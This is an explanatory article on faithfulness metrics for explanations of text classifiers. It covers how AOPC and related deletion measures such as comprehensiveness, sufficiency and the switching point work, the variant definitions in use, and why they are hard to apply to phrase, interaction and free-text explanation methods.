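# Why faithfulness metrics such as AOPC are hard to apply to new explanation methods, and when human evaluation is used instead

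## Explanations of text classifiers, and what it means for one to be faithful

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or toxic and harmless online comments. For each text, it computes a probability for every category, and the category with the highest probability is the predicted label. For example, a review that gets 0.92 for "negative" and 0.08 for "positive" is labelled "negative", with a probability score of 0.92. Developers train the classifier on texts that people have already labelled, using an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its predicted labels mostly match the human ones.

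A classifier is trained to give right answers, regardless of which words it uses to reach them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. They found that the words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

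The 94% figure did not reveal this fault. An explanation here is an account of why a classifier gave one particular text its label, and people want explanations largely to catch faults like this.

### Feature attribution

The most common explanation for text is a feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's output. The parts are usually words or tokens, which are words or word fragments that the model processes as single units. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, gives the example of a film reviewer who calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive but complains that the film wastes him. A neural network wrongly labelled the review positive. The attribution put "funniest" and "hilarious" among the words that counted towards "positive" and "disappointment" among those that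 counted most against it, so a reader can see roughly how the mistake happened.

Several methods produce such scores. Word omission is the plainest: delete a word, run the classifier again, and take the fall in the predicted label's probability as the word's score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) extends the same idea to phrases and to units inside the network. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on all of them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving most influence to the copies nearest the original; the weights of that small model are the word scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveals the words of the text one at a time, records how far the model's expected output moves as each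 one arrives, and averages that movement over every possible order of arrival. (The number of orders explodes with the length of the text, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.)

Other methods use the inside of the network. Inside a neural network a list of numbers, called an embedding, stands for each word, and a gradient method calculates how steeply the output would change if those numbers changed very slightly. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients at many points on a straight line from a blank input, the baseline, to the real one. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

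$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and the scores of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the whole difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the blank. Attention weights, finally, are numbers that some networks compute to set how strongly each token draws on each of the others, and some researchers read them directly as importance scores.

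All of these methods produce a list of words with numbers attached, but those numbers aren't necessarily right.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP stands for natural language processing), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a feature attribution, this means how accurately it reflects what the model relied on for a given output.

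Suppose a sentiment model has learned from its training data that reviews of films by a director named Marlow are usually negative. It labels the sentence "Marlow has made another dull thriller" negative because of the name alone. Changing "dull" to "gripping" leaves the label negative, while changing the name flips it. An explanation that highlights "Marlow" is therefore faithful, though readers will find it strange because a name is not an opinion. They will find an explanation that highlights "dull" sensible, but it is unfaithful. Someone who saw only that explanation would conclude that the model handles reviews more or less as a person would, and would not expect it to label praise for a Marlow film negative.

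Real classifiers can give large weights to people's names as well as to words that express an opinion. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews. The words with the largest positive weights included "spielberg" along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal had a larger negative weight than the word "failure". *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) also found Spielberg's name grouped with words that express praise.

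An explanation can be completely faithful but not at all plausible, or the reverse. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) describe both extremes in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful, but no one could understand it. A developer could also ask people which words would sway them and present their answers as the model's reasons, which would be convincing but have no connection with the model.

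Most of the harm comes from explanations that are convincing but misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using them to make predictions. Anyone who treated the attention weights as an explanation would have wrongly concluded that the model had no gender bias.

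Faithfulness is still loosely defined. It is unclear what a model's "reasoning process" is, or how to compare one with another. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in 2020, and neither did Lyu and colleagues in 2024. Researchers tend to devise a test and let it stand in for the definition, so two papers can both report on "faithfulness" but measure different things. Jacovi and Goldberg also want the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge, and no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

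### The missing answer key

A classifier's accuracy is easy to check because people have labelled the test texts and anyone can count the matches. Explanations have no such labels. A reference explanation would have to list what the network relied on for a particular text, and that information is spread across a great many weights that mean nothing to a person individually. Asking people to write the reference explanations does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation method.

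Researchers have built benchmarks from the words that people mark as telling. But in the sentence about Marlow, every annotator would mark "dull", so the faithful explanation would fail the benchmark and the false one would pass.

An odd-looking explanation does not prove much either. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. For a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the scores marked "charles" as a trigger for "yes or no". They concluded that the network had learned an undesirable correlation. They may well be right, but the scores alone cannot establish this because, as they acknowledge, no empirical test they could think of could separate three possible sources of a strange result.

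One possible source is the model, which may rely on "charles", just as the newsgroup classifier seems to have relied on "Posting". Another is the attribution method, which may have given the word the wrong score. The third is the data, by which Sundararajan and colleagues mean inputs altered for a test. If a researcher scrambles the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and the network's score drops, the pixels may have been important, or the score may have dropped only because the training data contained no pictures like the scrambled one.

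"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" replaces empirical tests with axioms, properties that any acceptable method must have. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the model's output differs too. Plain gradients violate this axiom. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit even though it alone caused the rise. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because it adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, which includes the slope as well as the flat part.

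The axioms rule out some bad methods, but Lyu and colleagues regard them as necessary conditions at best, so a method can satisfy all of them and still be unfaithful. They also reject the axiom that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same explanation, pointing out that two sorting algorithms can return the same list by quite different steps.

A further difficulty is that two respectable methods can disagree about what an output relied on even when the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both numbers and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. SHAP averages over the orders in which the numbers can be switched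 from their baseline values to their input values. It gives each number one half, because the output changes only when the second one is switched. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

### Models whose word contributions are known

Linear models are the exception. The usual one for text is logistic regression, which holds a single weight for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies each weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds up the products, and converts the sum $s$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. A word that occurs twice and has a weight of −1.5 therefore contributes −3 to the sum, and there is nothing more to find out about it. This is how Wang and Culotta could see what their classifier did with Spielberg's name without any explanation method. (Even here there is a choice of zero point.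 For a linear model whose features are independent, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so it measures each word against a typical text and not against an empty one.)

Researchers can test an explanation method against a model of this kind. Nguyen included logistic regression in her experiments for that purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limited them to at most ten features per review, and counted how many of those features each explanation method recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% on average. A rival procedure that removes one word at a time did substantially worse on the decision trees, where changing a single feature often doesn't change the prediction.

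That last result calls for caution, because a method that works on one type of model may not work on another, and the models that most need explaining are neural networks. Researchers partly address this by planting a cue that a network has to use. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments that randomly reassign the labels of a set of reviews, then change every article to "the" in the reviews now labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. Any network that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation should point to them. Lyu and colleagues still class this as a sanity check, along with the tests on linear models. A method that finds a planted cue in altered text may miss what a network relies on in ordinary text.

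Researchers have evaluated explanations of ordinary networks on ordinary text in two ways. One is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest, run the classifier again and measure how far its score falls. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is based on this idea. The other is to ask people. Nguyen, for example, showed crowd workers texts with the top-ranked words highlighted and had them guess which label the classifier had given. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude this kind of evidence from any test of faithfulness.

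## How AOPC and related deletion metrics work

AOPC began as a test for explanations of image classifiers. These explanations are usually heatmaps that colour each pixel by its contribution to the predicted label. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces the test to "pixel flipping", which researchers introduced on small pictures of handwritten digits. They changed the pixels that the heatmap marked as most relevant and tracked the classifier's score. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the procedure to colour photographs and called the resulting number the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

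"Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned" divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the heatmap. It then overwrote the squares with random colours, one at a time and most relevant first. After each step, it recorded the classifier's new score for the label originally predicted. A plot of these scores against the number of overwritten squares is the perturbation curve. It starts at the score for the intact photograph and drops as more squares are overwritten. If the squares that matter are at the top of the ranking, the curve drops early, which leaves a large area between the curve and a horizontal line at the starting score. AOPC is essentially that area divided by the number of points on the curve.

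Samek and colleagues overwrote only the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of the photograph, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. They used random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. Since almost any damage to a photograph lowers the score a little, they also overwrote squares in random order as a baseline. On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the highest AOPC. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. On one collection, heatmaps made from plain gradients did worse than the random order.

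In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero, since text has no pixels to overwrite. They tested a neural network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. For posts it had sorted correctly, they deleted words starting with the most relevant and tracked the fall in accuracy. For posts it had sorted wrongly, they deleted the words that counted most against the right topic, which should raise accuracy. Of the methods compared, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the steepest fall and the steepest rise. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) extends the experiment to three networks.

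This design requires the true topic of every post, both to calculate the words' relevance and to count correct answers. True labels are usually unavailable outside experiments, so Nguyen instead explained the label that the classifier had predicted and measured how much that label's probability fell, as Samek and colleagues had done for photographs.

### The formula for text

Nguyen's formula is

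$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..k}) \right] \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a document and $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted label. $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ is $x$ without the $k$ words that the explanation ranks highest, and $f(x_{\setminus 1..k})$ is the probability of the original label for that shortened text, even if the classifier now predicts another label. $K$ is the number of deletion steps, which Nguyen set to 10. The angle brackets with the subscript $p(x)$ denote the average over all documents. A higher AOPC is better.

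Nguyen's formula divides by $K+1$ although it adds up only $K$ drops. The divisor comes from Samek and colleagues, whose sum also includes $k = 0$, where nothing has been deleted and the drop is zero. Nguyen left out that term but kept the divisor. Other papers divide by a different number or delete different amounts of text, so their scores are not interchangeable with Nguyen's.

To see what the formula measures, suppose a model gives the sentence "The plot is painfully dull" a score of 0.95 for "negative". Two explanations of that score pick out the same three words but rank them differently.

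| Words deleted | Explanation A (dull, painfully, plot) | Explanation B (plot, painfully, dull) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Top word | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Top two words | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| All three words | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For explanation A, the drops are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.47. They add up to 1.27, and dividing by 4 gives an AOPC of 0.32. For explanation B, the drops are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.47, which add up to 0.59 and give an AOPC of 0.15. Both deletions leave the same two words, "The is", so the AOPCs differ only because the score falls earlier for A.

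AOPC depends only on how the words rank by attribution score. An attribution that gives "dull" 0.90 and "painfully" 0.05 gets the same AOPC as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, although a reader would draw quite different conclusions from them.

The formula also works for words that count against the predicted label. If an explanation identifies them correctly, deleting them makes the classifier more confident, so the drops are negative and a lower AOPC is better.

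### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations are rationales, sets of words singled out as the reason for a decision, without individual scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support each label, and proposed two measures of whether a model relied on a rationale. For a model $m$, a text $x$, a rationale $r$ and the predicted label $j$,

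$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the label's probability falls when the rationale is deleted from the text. A large fall is good because it indicates that the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only the rationale is kept, and a small fall is good. If the rationale is "painfully dull", deleting it from the example sentence lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. If the probability is 0.94 for the phrase alone, sufficiency is 0.01. Either measure can be negative, which means that the probability rose when part of the text was removed.

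The two measures can disagree when several words in a text support the same label. In "The plot is dull and the acting is dreadful", the word "dull" may be enough to produce the label "negative", which gives excellent sufficiency. But deleting "dull" leaves "dreadful" in place, so the model's score for "negative" may hardly change, leaving comprehensiveness close to zero. The length of the rationale also matters, because a rationale that contains the entire text has a perfect sufficiency of zero but explains nothing.

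A researcher applying these measures to a feature attribution has to decide how many of the top-ranked words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. Because any single cut-off is arbitrary, they also compute the measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, which they call AOPC too. Percentages suit their benchmark better than a fixed ten words because its texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to medical articles averaging 4,761.

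DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME for the same network on film reviews. The attention weights agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with random scores at 0.058). Attention weights were therefore the more plausible explanation but, by this measure, the less faithful one. On e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, attention weights beat random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but did worse than random on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they don't claim that their metrics are the best available.

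Like AOPC, both measures require the probability of the original label on altered text. They require human rationales only to set a cut-off from the rationales' average length.

### Switching point and log-odds

Nguyen's other measure, the switching point, is the share of a document's words that must be deleted, starting with the most important, before the predicted label changes. A lower value is better. The measure needs only the predicted label, so it works on classifiers that don't output probabilities.

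The switching point captures less detail than AOPC. In the "painfully dull" example, suppose there are only two labels and a tie at 0.50 leaves the label unchanged. For both explanations A and B, the label changes once three of the five words are deleted, so both have a switching point of 60%, although A has about twice the AOPC of B.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses the same measure under the name "fraction of tokens". It also uses an even coarser one, which is how often deleting the top-ranked token changes the label. The coarser measure may provide little information, judging by *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), which found that erasing the highest attention weight in a network left its decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions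 with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also counts label changes instead of falls in probability, but does so after every 5% of the tokens.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that the choice between such measures can reverse a ranking. They used four methods to explain a network's label for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked best and word omission worst by the fraction of tokens, while sufficiency ranked word omission best and LIME worst. They then checked how often each of six metrics rated an explanation from an established method above random scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, and the two measures based on label changes did worst. This check assumes that the established methods are more faithful than chance, which is reasonable on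 average, but passing it does not show that a metric can distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

Log-odds scores keep the probabilities but put them on a different scale. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, replaced the top-ranked words (20% of each text in their main results) with a padding token, a filler that carries no meaning. In the notation of Nguyen's formula, they calculated

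$$\left\langle \log\frac{f(x_{\text{pad}})}{f(x)} \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

where $x_{\text{pad}}$ is the padded version of the text $x$. Lower is better, because a faithful explanation should make the probability on the padded text small. A fall from 0.95 to 0.48 and a fall from 0.52 to 0.05 are both worth 0.47 in AOPC, but they contribute −0.68 and −2.34 here. Like AOPC, the measure requires probabilities, and it depends heavily on very small ones.

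The name "log-odds" is misleading because the formula is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. The ordinary log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, and they also stretch the scale near 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.95 is only 0.049 in probability but 3.96 in log-odds, more than the 3.02 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.48.

This choice can determine whether an experiment finds a difference. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares two SHAP-type methods, S1-SHAP and KernelSHAP (a standard approximation of SHAP), on four models. S1-SHAP is significantly better when measured in log-odds (p = 0.004), but there is no detectable difference when measured by AOPC in plain probabilities on natural inputs (p = 0.606).

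### Different measures with the same name

"AOPC" now refers to several different calculations. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) uses Nguyen's formula unchanged, with ten words. Chen and colleagues delete the top 20% of words and report that single drop, without averaging over steps. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) also measures a single level. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) delete tokens until none remain, and they measure sufficiency by deleting in the reverse order, starting with the lowest-ranked token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages differences in log-probability instead of probability.

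| Version | How parts are removed | Amounts removed | Divisor | Quantity that falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | Random colours | 1 to 100 squares | Steps + 1 | Classifier's score |
| Nguyen | Deletion | 1 to 10 words | Steps + 1 | Probability |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Deletion | Top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens | Levels + 1 | Probability |
| Chan and colleagues | Deletion | Top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens | Levels | Probability |
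| Chen and colleagues | Deletion | Top 20% of words | None | Probability |
| Edin and colleagues | Mask token | Every token in turn | Tokens | Model's output |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | Masking | 1 to 5 tokens, or 1 to 5% of long texts | Levels | Log-probability |

The difference in divisor is inconvenient but matters little, because it changes every explanation method's score by the same proportion. With five levels, the same drops give a score 20% higher in Chan and colleagues' version than in DeYoung and colleagues' version.

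The choice of how many words to remove matters more. If the only measurement were taken after removing 60% of the words, explanations A and B would both score 0.47, because the same three words would be gone. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020) had this problem when it removed the top five words and got very similar scores for different models on TREC, a dataset of questions. The sentences in TREC average ten words, so five deletions probably remove everything informative regardless of order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formally treats the chosen removal levels and their weights in the average as part of the test's definition.

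The way words are removed can reverse a ranking of explanation methods. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) reports AOPC both with words deleted and with words replaced by padding tokens. On one of its two datasets, with 10% of the words replaced by padding, word omission scored 34.8, LIME 32.8 and L-Shapley, a fast relative of SHAP, 31.9. When the words were deleted instead, the order was reversed, with L-Shapley at 38.8, LIME at 36.6 and word omission at 34.6. These gaps are small, but researchers often call one method the best based on gaps of this size.

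### Nguyen's automatic results

Nguyen's experiments of 2018, which she paired with a crowdsourcing experiment, are an early test of how these measures behave on text. She used newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism and a set of positive and negative film reviews. On each she trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network with a single layer of 512 hidden units. The explanation methods were random words, LIME with 500 to 5,000 altered copies of the text, word omission and, for the network only, plain gradients. These are the AOPC scores for words that support the predicted label, with $K = 10$:

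| Method | Newsgroups, logistic regression | Newsgroups, neural network | Films, logistic regression | Films, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 0.186 | 0.128 | 0.317 | 0.213 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.213 | 0.139 | 0.369 | 0.243 |
| Plain gradients | – | 0.142 | – | 0.244 |
| Word omission | 0.234 | 0.142 | 0.372 | 0.244 |

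The logistic regression columns are the most informative because the right answer is known. Word omission ranks words by their actual contributions to the model's sum, so it is the optimal method for that model, and AOPC ranks it first. Random words score close to zero. LIME improves steadily with more copies, reaching 91% of the optimal score on the newsgroups and 99% on the films. AOPC therefore orders the methods correctly on this model, although logistic regression can be interpreted without them.

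No such check exists for the neural network. Word omission again scores best on AOPC, but the metric may favour it because both rely on deleting words. Chen and colleagues suspected this bias when word omission beat their more elaborate method at small deletion levels.

The switching points mostly agree with AOPC. For logistic regression on the newsgroups, the label changed after deleting 16% of the words when word omission ranked them, 19% when LIME ranked them using 5,000 copies, and 86% when the order was random. On film reviews, the figure for word omission was 4.5%. Nguyen suggests this is because a few words such as "terrific" can determine the sentiment of a review, while the evidence for a topic is spread over many words.

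For the neural network on the newsgroups, however, deleting words in the order ranked by plain gradients changed the label after 22% of the words, compared with 27% for word omission, even though word omission had a marginally higher AOPC. This is probably because AOPC stops after ten words, while the switching point depends on the ranking of a much larger part of the post.

Nguyen also found that both measures depend strongly on the classifier's confidence. For the neural network on film reviews, with word omission as the explanation method, the rank correlation between confidence and AOPC was −0.865. The more confident the classifier was, the less ten deletions tended to lower its score. Deleting random words gave a correlation of only −0.168, so the effect came largely from deleting words that matter. A low AOPC on a review may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that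 the classifier had plenty of other evidence.

### What the metric presupposes

Researchers still use these measures routinely. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies AOPC versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to LIME and KernelSHAP explanations, using the top 10% to 50% of tokens. For a new explanation method or a new kind of model, the result is meaningful only if five conditions hold.

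1. The explanation must rank parts of the input. AOPC is a function of the deletion order, and without a ranking there is no order to follow.

2. It must be possible to remove those parts, and the researcher has to decide what removal means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the meaning of a feature's absence among the mathematical choices that define an attribution method. The same choice comes up again in the metric, and the two should preferably match. Edin and colleagues use the same mask token for the explanation methods that remove words and for the test.

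3. The model must provide a numerical score for one fixed output. For a classifier this is the probability of the label it first predicted. A language model that writes free text has no such label, so *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) fixes both the prompt and one particular response before it scores the prompt's tokens. The switching point is less demanding and needs only a label that can change.

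4. The model must behave meaningfully on the edited text. The score of 0.48 for "The is" enters the AOPC of both explanations in the example, although no reviewer writes such a sentence and the model may never have encountered one like it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this condition, under the name "validity", part of its definition of faithfulness: the model's training must have covered the kind of altered input that the attribution relies on.

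5. The scores must lie on a scale that permits the comparison in question. Explanation A's 0.32 is better than explanation B's 0.15 because the model, the sentence, the number of steps and the method of removal are all the same. On another model, 0.32 could be close to the best score that any word order can reach or far below it, which is why Edin and colleagues proposed a normalised AOPC.

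## When there is no word ranking to delete by, or no score to track

AOPC works well when the explanation ranks words and the model is a classifier that returns probabilities. Many newer explanation methods instead score phrases, pairs of words or directions inside the network, and some produce a few sentences of prose. Many newer models write their answers instead of choosing a label, and some return no probabilities. For some of these combinations, researchers can't compute AOPC. For others, they must first convert the explanation into a word ranking, which loses information, or they can compute AOPC directly but it measures something different.

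### Phrase scores

Suppose a sentiment model labels the sentence "The film is not bad" positive, and its probability for "positive" varies as follows when words are missing:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The film is not bad | 0.80 |
| The film is not | 0.30 |
| The film is bad | 0.05 |
| The film is | 0.55 |

Compared with "The film is", adding "not" alone lowers the probability by 0.25 and adding "bad" alone lowers it by 0.50, but adding both raises it by 0.25. A feature group attribution method, such as Integrated Directional Gradients, scores sets of words as well as single words. It can represent this effect correctly by giving "not bad" a positive score and each of its words a negative one.

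Computing AOPC requires an order for deleting words, and these scores don't determine one. Ranking by single-word scores would put "not" and "bad" last, behind "film", even though the phrase they form is the reason for the label. Ranking by phrase scores would put them first but wouldn't rank one above the other. With Nguyen's formula and two deletions, deleting "not" first gives drops of 0.75 and 0.25 and an AOPC of 0.33. Deleting "bad" first gives drops of 0.50 and 0.25 and an AOPC of 0.25. Deleting the whole phrase in one step gives a single drop of 0.25 and an AOPC of 0.13. The explanation is the same each time, so the differences come entirely from how the researcher chooses to delete the words.

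Deleting whole phrases makes it hard to compare methods fairly, because phrases differ in length. One method's top phrase may have two words and another's nine, and deleting the longer one will usually change the prediction more. Phrases also overlap. Once "not bad" is deleted, the score for "is not bad" refers to words that are no longer there.

SHAP avoids the problem by always giving single words a score. If "not" and "bad" are the only features and the other words stay fixed, SHAP gives "not" 0.25 and "bad" zero, because "bad" lowers the model's score on its own and raises it by the same amount after "not". Ranking the words by these values gives the deletion order with the highest AOPC, 0.33. But a reader would conclude that "bad" played no part in the decision, even though removing it changes the label.

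### Turning word interactions into a ranking

Some methods score pairs of words directly. A common definition of the interaction between two words is the probability with both present, minus the probabilities with only one of them present, plus the probability with neither. For "not bad" this is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.55 = 1.00, a very strong interaction. This score is for the pair, so it can't be used to compute AOPC until someone divides it between the two words.

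*Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* ranks words with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. Each word becomes a node in a graph and each interaction an edge. PageRank can be pictured as a walker moving from word to word, choosing heavier edges more often and occasionally jumping to a random word. Words are ranked by the share of time the walker spends at them. The researchers then delete the top 20% of words and measure the fall in probability.

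The method being tested uses directed edges. The edge from "might" to "not" is the extra contribution that "not" makes when "might" is present. In the sentence "you might not buy the ideas", which the network labelled negative, that edge has a weight of 0.044 and the reverse edge has 0.015. The edges leading to "not" add up to 0.40, more than twice the total for any other word, so "not" is the most important word by this measure, which seems sensible.

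On short film reviews classified by the language model BERT, the best version of the method had an AOPC of 0.193, while the best rival, Archipelago, had 0.106. The conversion to a ranking may explain some of this large gap.

PageRank discards the information about which words are paired. If the edges have no direction and the random jumps are ignored, a word's rank is proportional to the total weight of its edges. Take the phrase "not bad but slow". One explanation links "not" with "bad" and "but" with "slow". Another links "not" with "slow" and "bad" with "but", which makes no sense. If all the links are equally strong, every word has one edge of the same weight in both explanations, so neither PageRank nor AOPC can distinguish them.

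Negative interactions are also a problem for PageRank, which was built for links that either exist or don't. Its random walker cannot follow an edge with a negative probability. In the same example sentence, the Shapley interaction index, a rival method, gave "not" a negative interaction with each of the other five words. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* acknowledges that a PageRank order can be misleading when edges are negative, so a rival's low AOPC may come from the conversion to a ranking rather than from its interactions. The researchers did not use PageRank for two other rivals, including HEDGE, the hierarchical method of Chen and colleagues. They ranked words by the scores at the bottom of each hierarchy and ignored the phrase scores above them, which those methods are designed to produce.

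The directions of the edges are also doubtful. Let $v(T)$ be the model's output when it sees only the words in the set $T$. For two words $i$ and $j$ outside $T$, the extra contribution of $i$ when $j$ is present is

$$[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})] - [v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)]$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ only changes the order of the terms, and the published formula averages over the sets $T$ with the same weights in both directions, so the two edges between a pair should be equal. Unless the code departs from the formula, the difference between 0.044 and 0.015 is probably estimation error, since the researchers estimated each edge from 500 random samples. The high AOPC may still be genuine, but it is not good evidence that direction matters. The choice of stand-ins for missing words clearly affects AOPC. For another network, RoBERTa, the method scored 0.166 on the same reviews with padding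 tokens and 0.429 with random words.

### A shared token budget

Another approach is to keep the explanations as they are and equalise only the number of words removed for each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this for tasks with two texts, such as deciding whether a premise supports a hypothesis. It compares scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each text, and pairs of spans, which are unbroken runs of tokens. A top-ranked token pair contains two tokens and a top-ranked span pair usually contains more, so removing the same number of items for each type of explanation would favour the spans.

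The span pairs therefore set the budget. If $T_E(x,k)$ is the set of distinct tokens in the top $k$ items of explanation $E$ for text $x$, the budget is

$$\theta_{x,k} = |T_{\text{span}}(x,k)|$$

and the other explanations supply as many items as they need to reach $\theta_{x,k}$ tokens. For example, suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis is "The man is asleep", and the top span pair links "playing a guitar" with "asleep". That makes four tokens. The token explanation supplies its top four tokens, and the token-pair explanation supplies its top two pairs if they have no token in common. The test replaces these tokens with mask tokens and runs the model again.

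It then checks whether the label has changed and ignores how much the probability falls. Its "comprehensiveness" is therefore closer to a switching point than to AOPC.

The 12 comparisons covered two datasets, two networks and three ways of computing the scores. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven and token pairs in five. Span pairs never came first on comprehensiveness, but they had the best sufficiency in seven. The thesis attributes their poor comprehensiveness to the extra words that make a span readable. In the guitar example, "a" takes up a quarter of the budget and probably contributes almost nothing.

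Like PageRank, the budget discards the links between tokens, because masking four tokens has the same effect whichever of them the explanation had paired. The thesis acknowledges that this flattens interactions, and its comparison with human annotations gives an idea of how much flattening can hide. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, token pairs from a Shapley method had an agreement of 3.96 with pairs that people had marked, on a scale of 0 to 100. Random pairs scored higher, at 10.23. When the same Shapley pairs were split into single tokens, their agreement with the human choices was 66.90, slightly better than the 65.86 for random tokens. These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but a test of either that uses only single tokens would miss the bad pairing.

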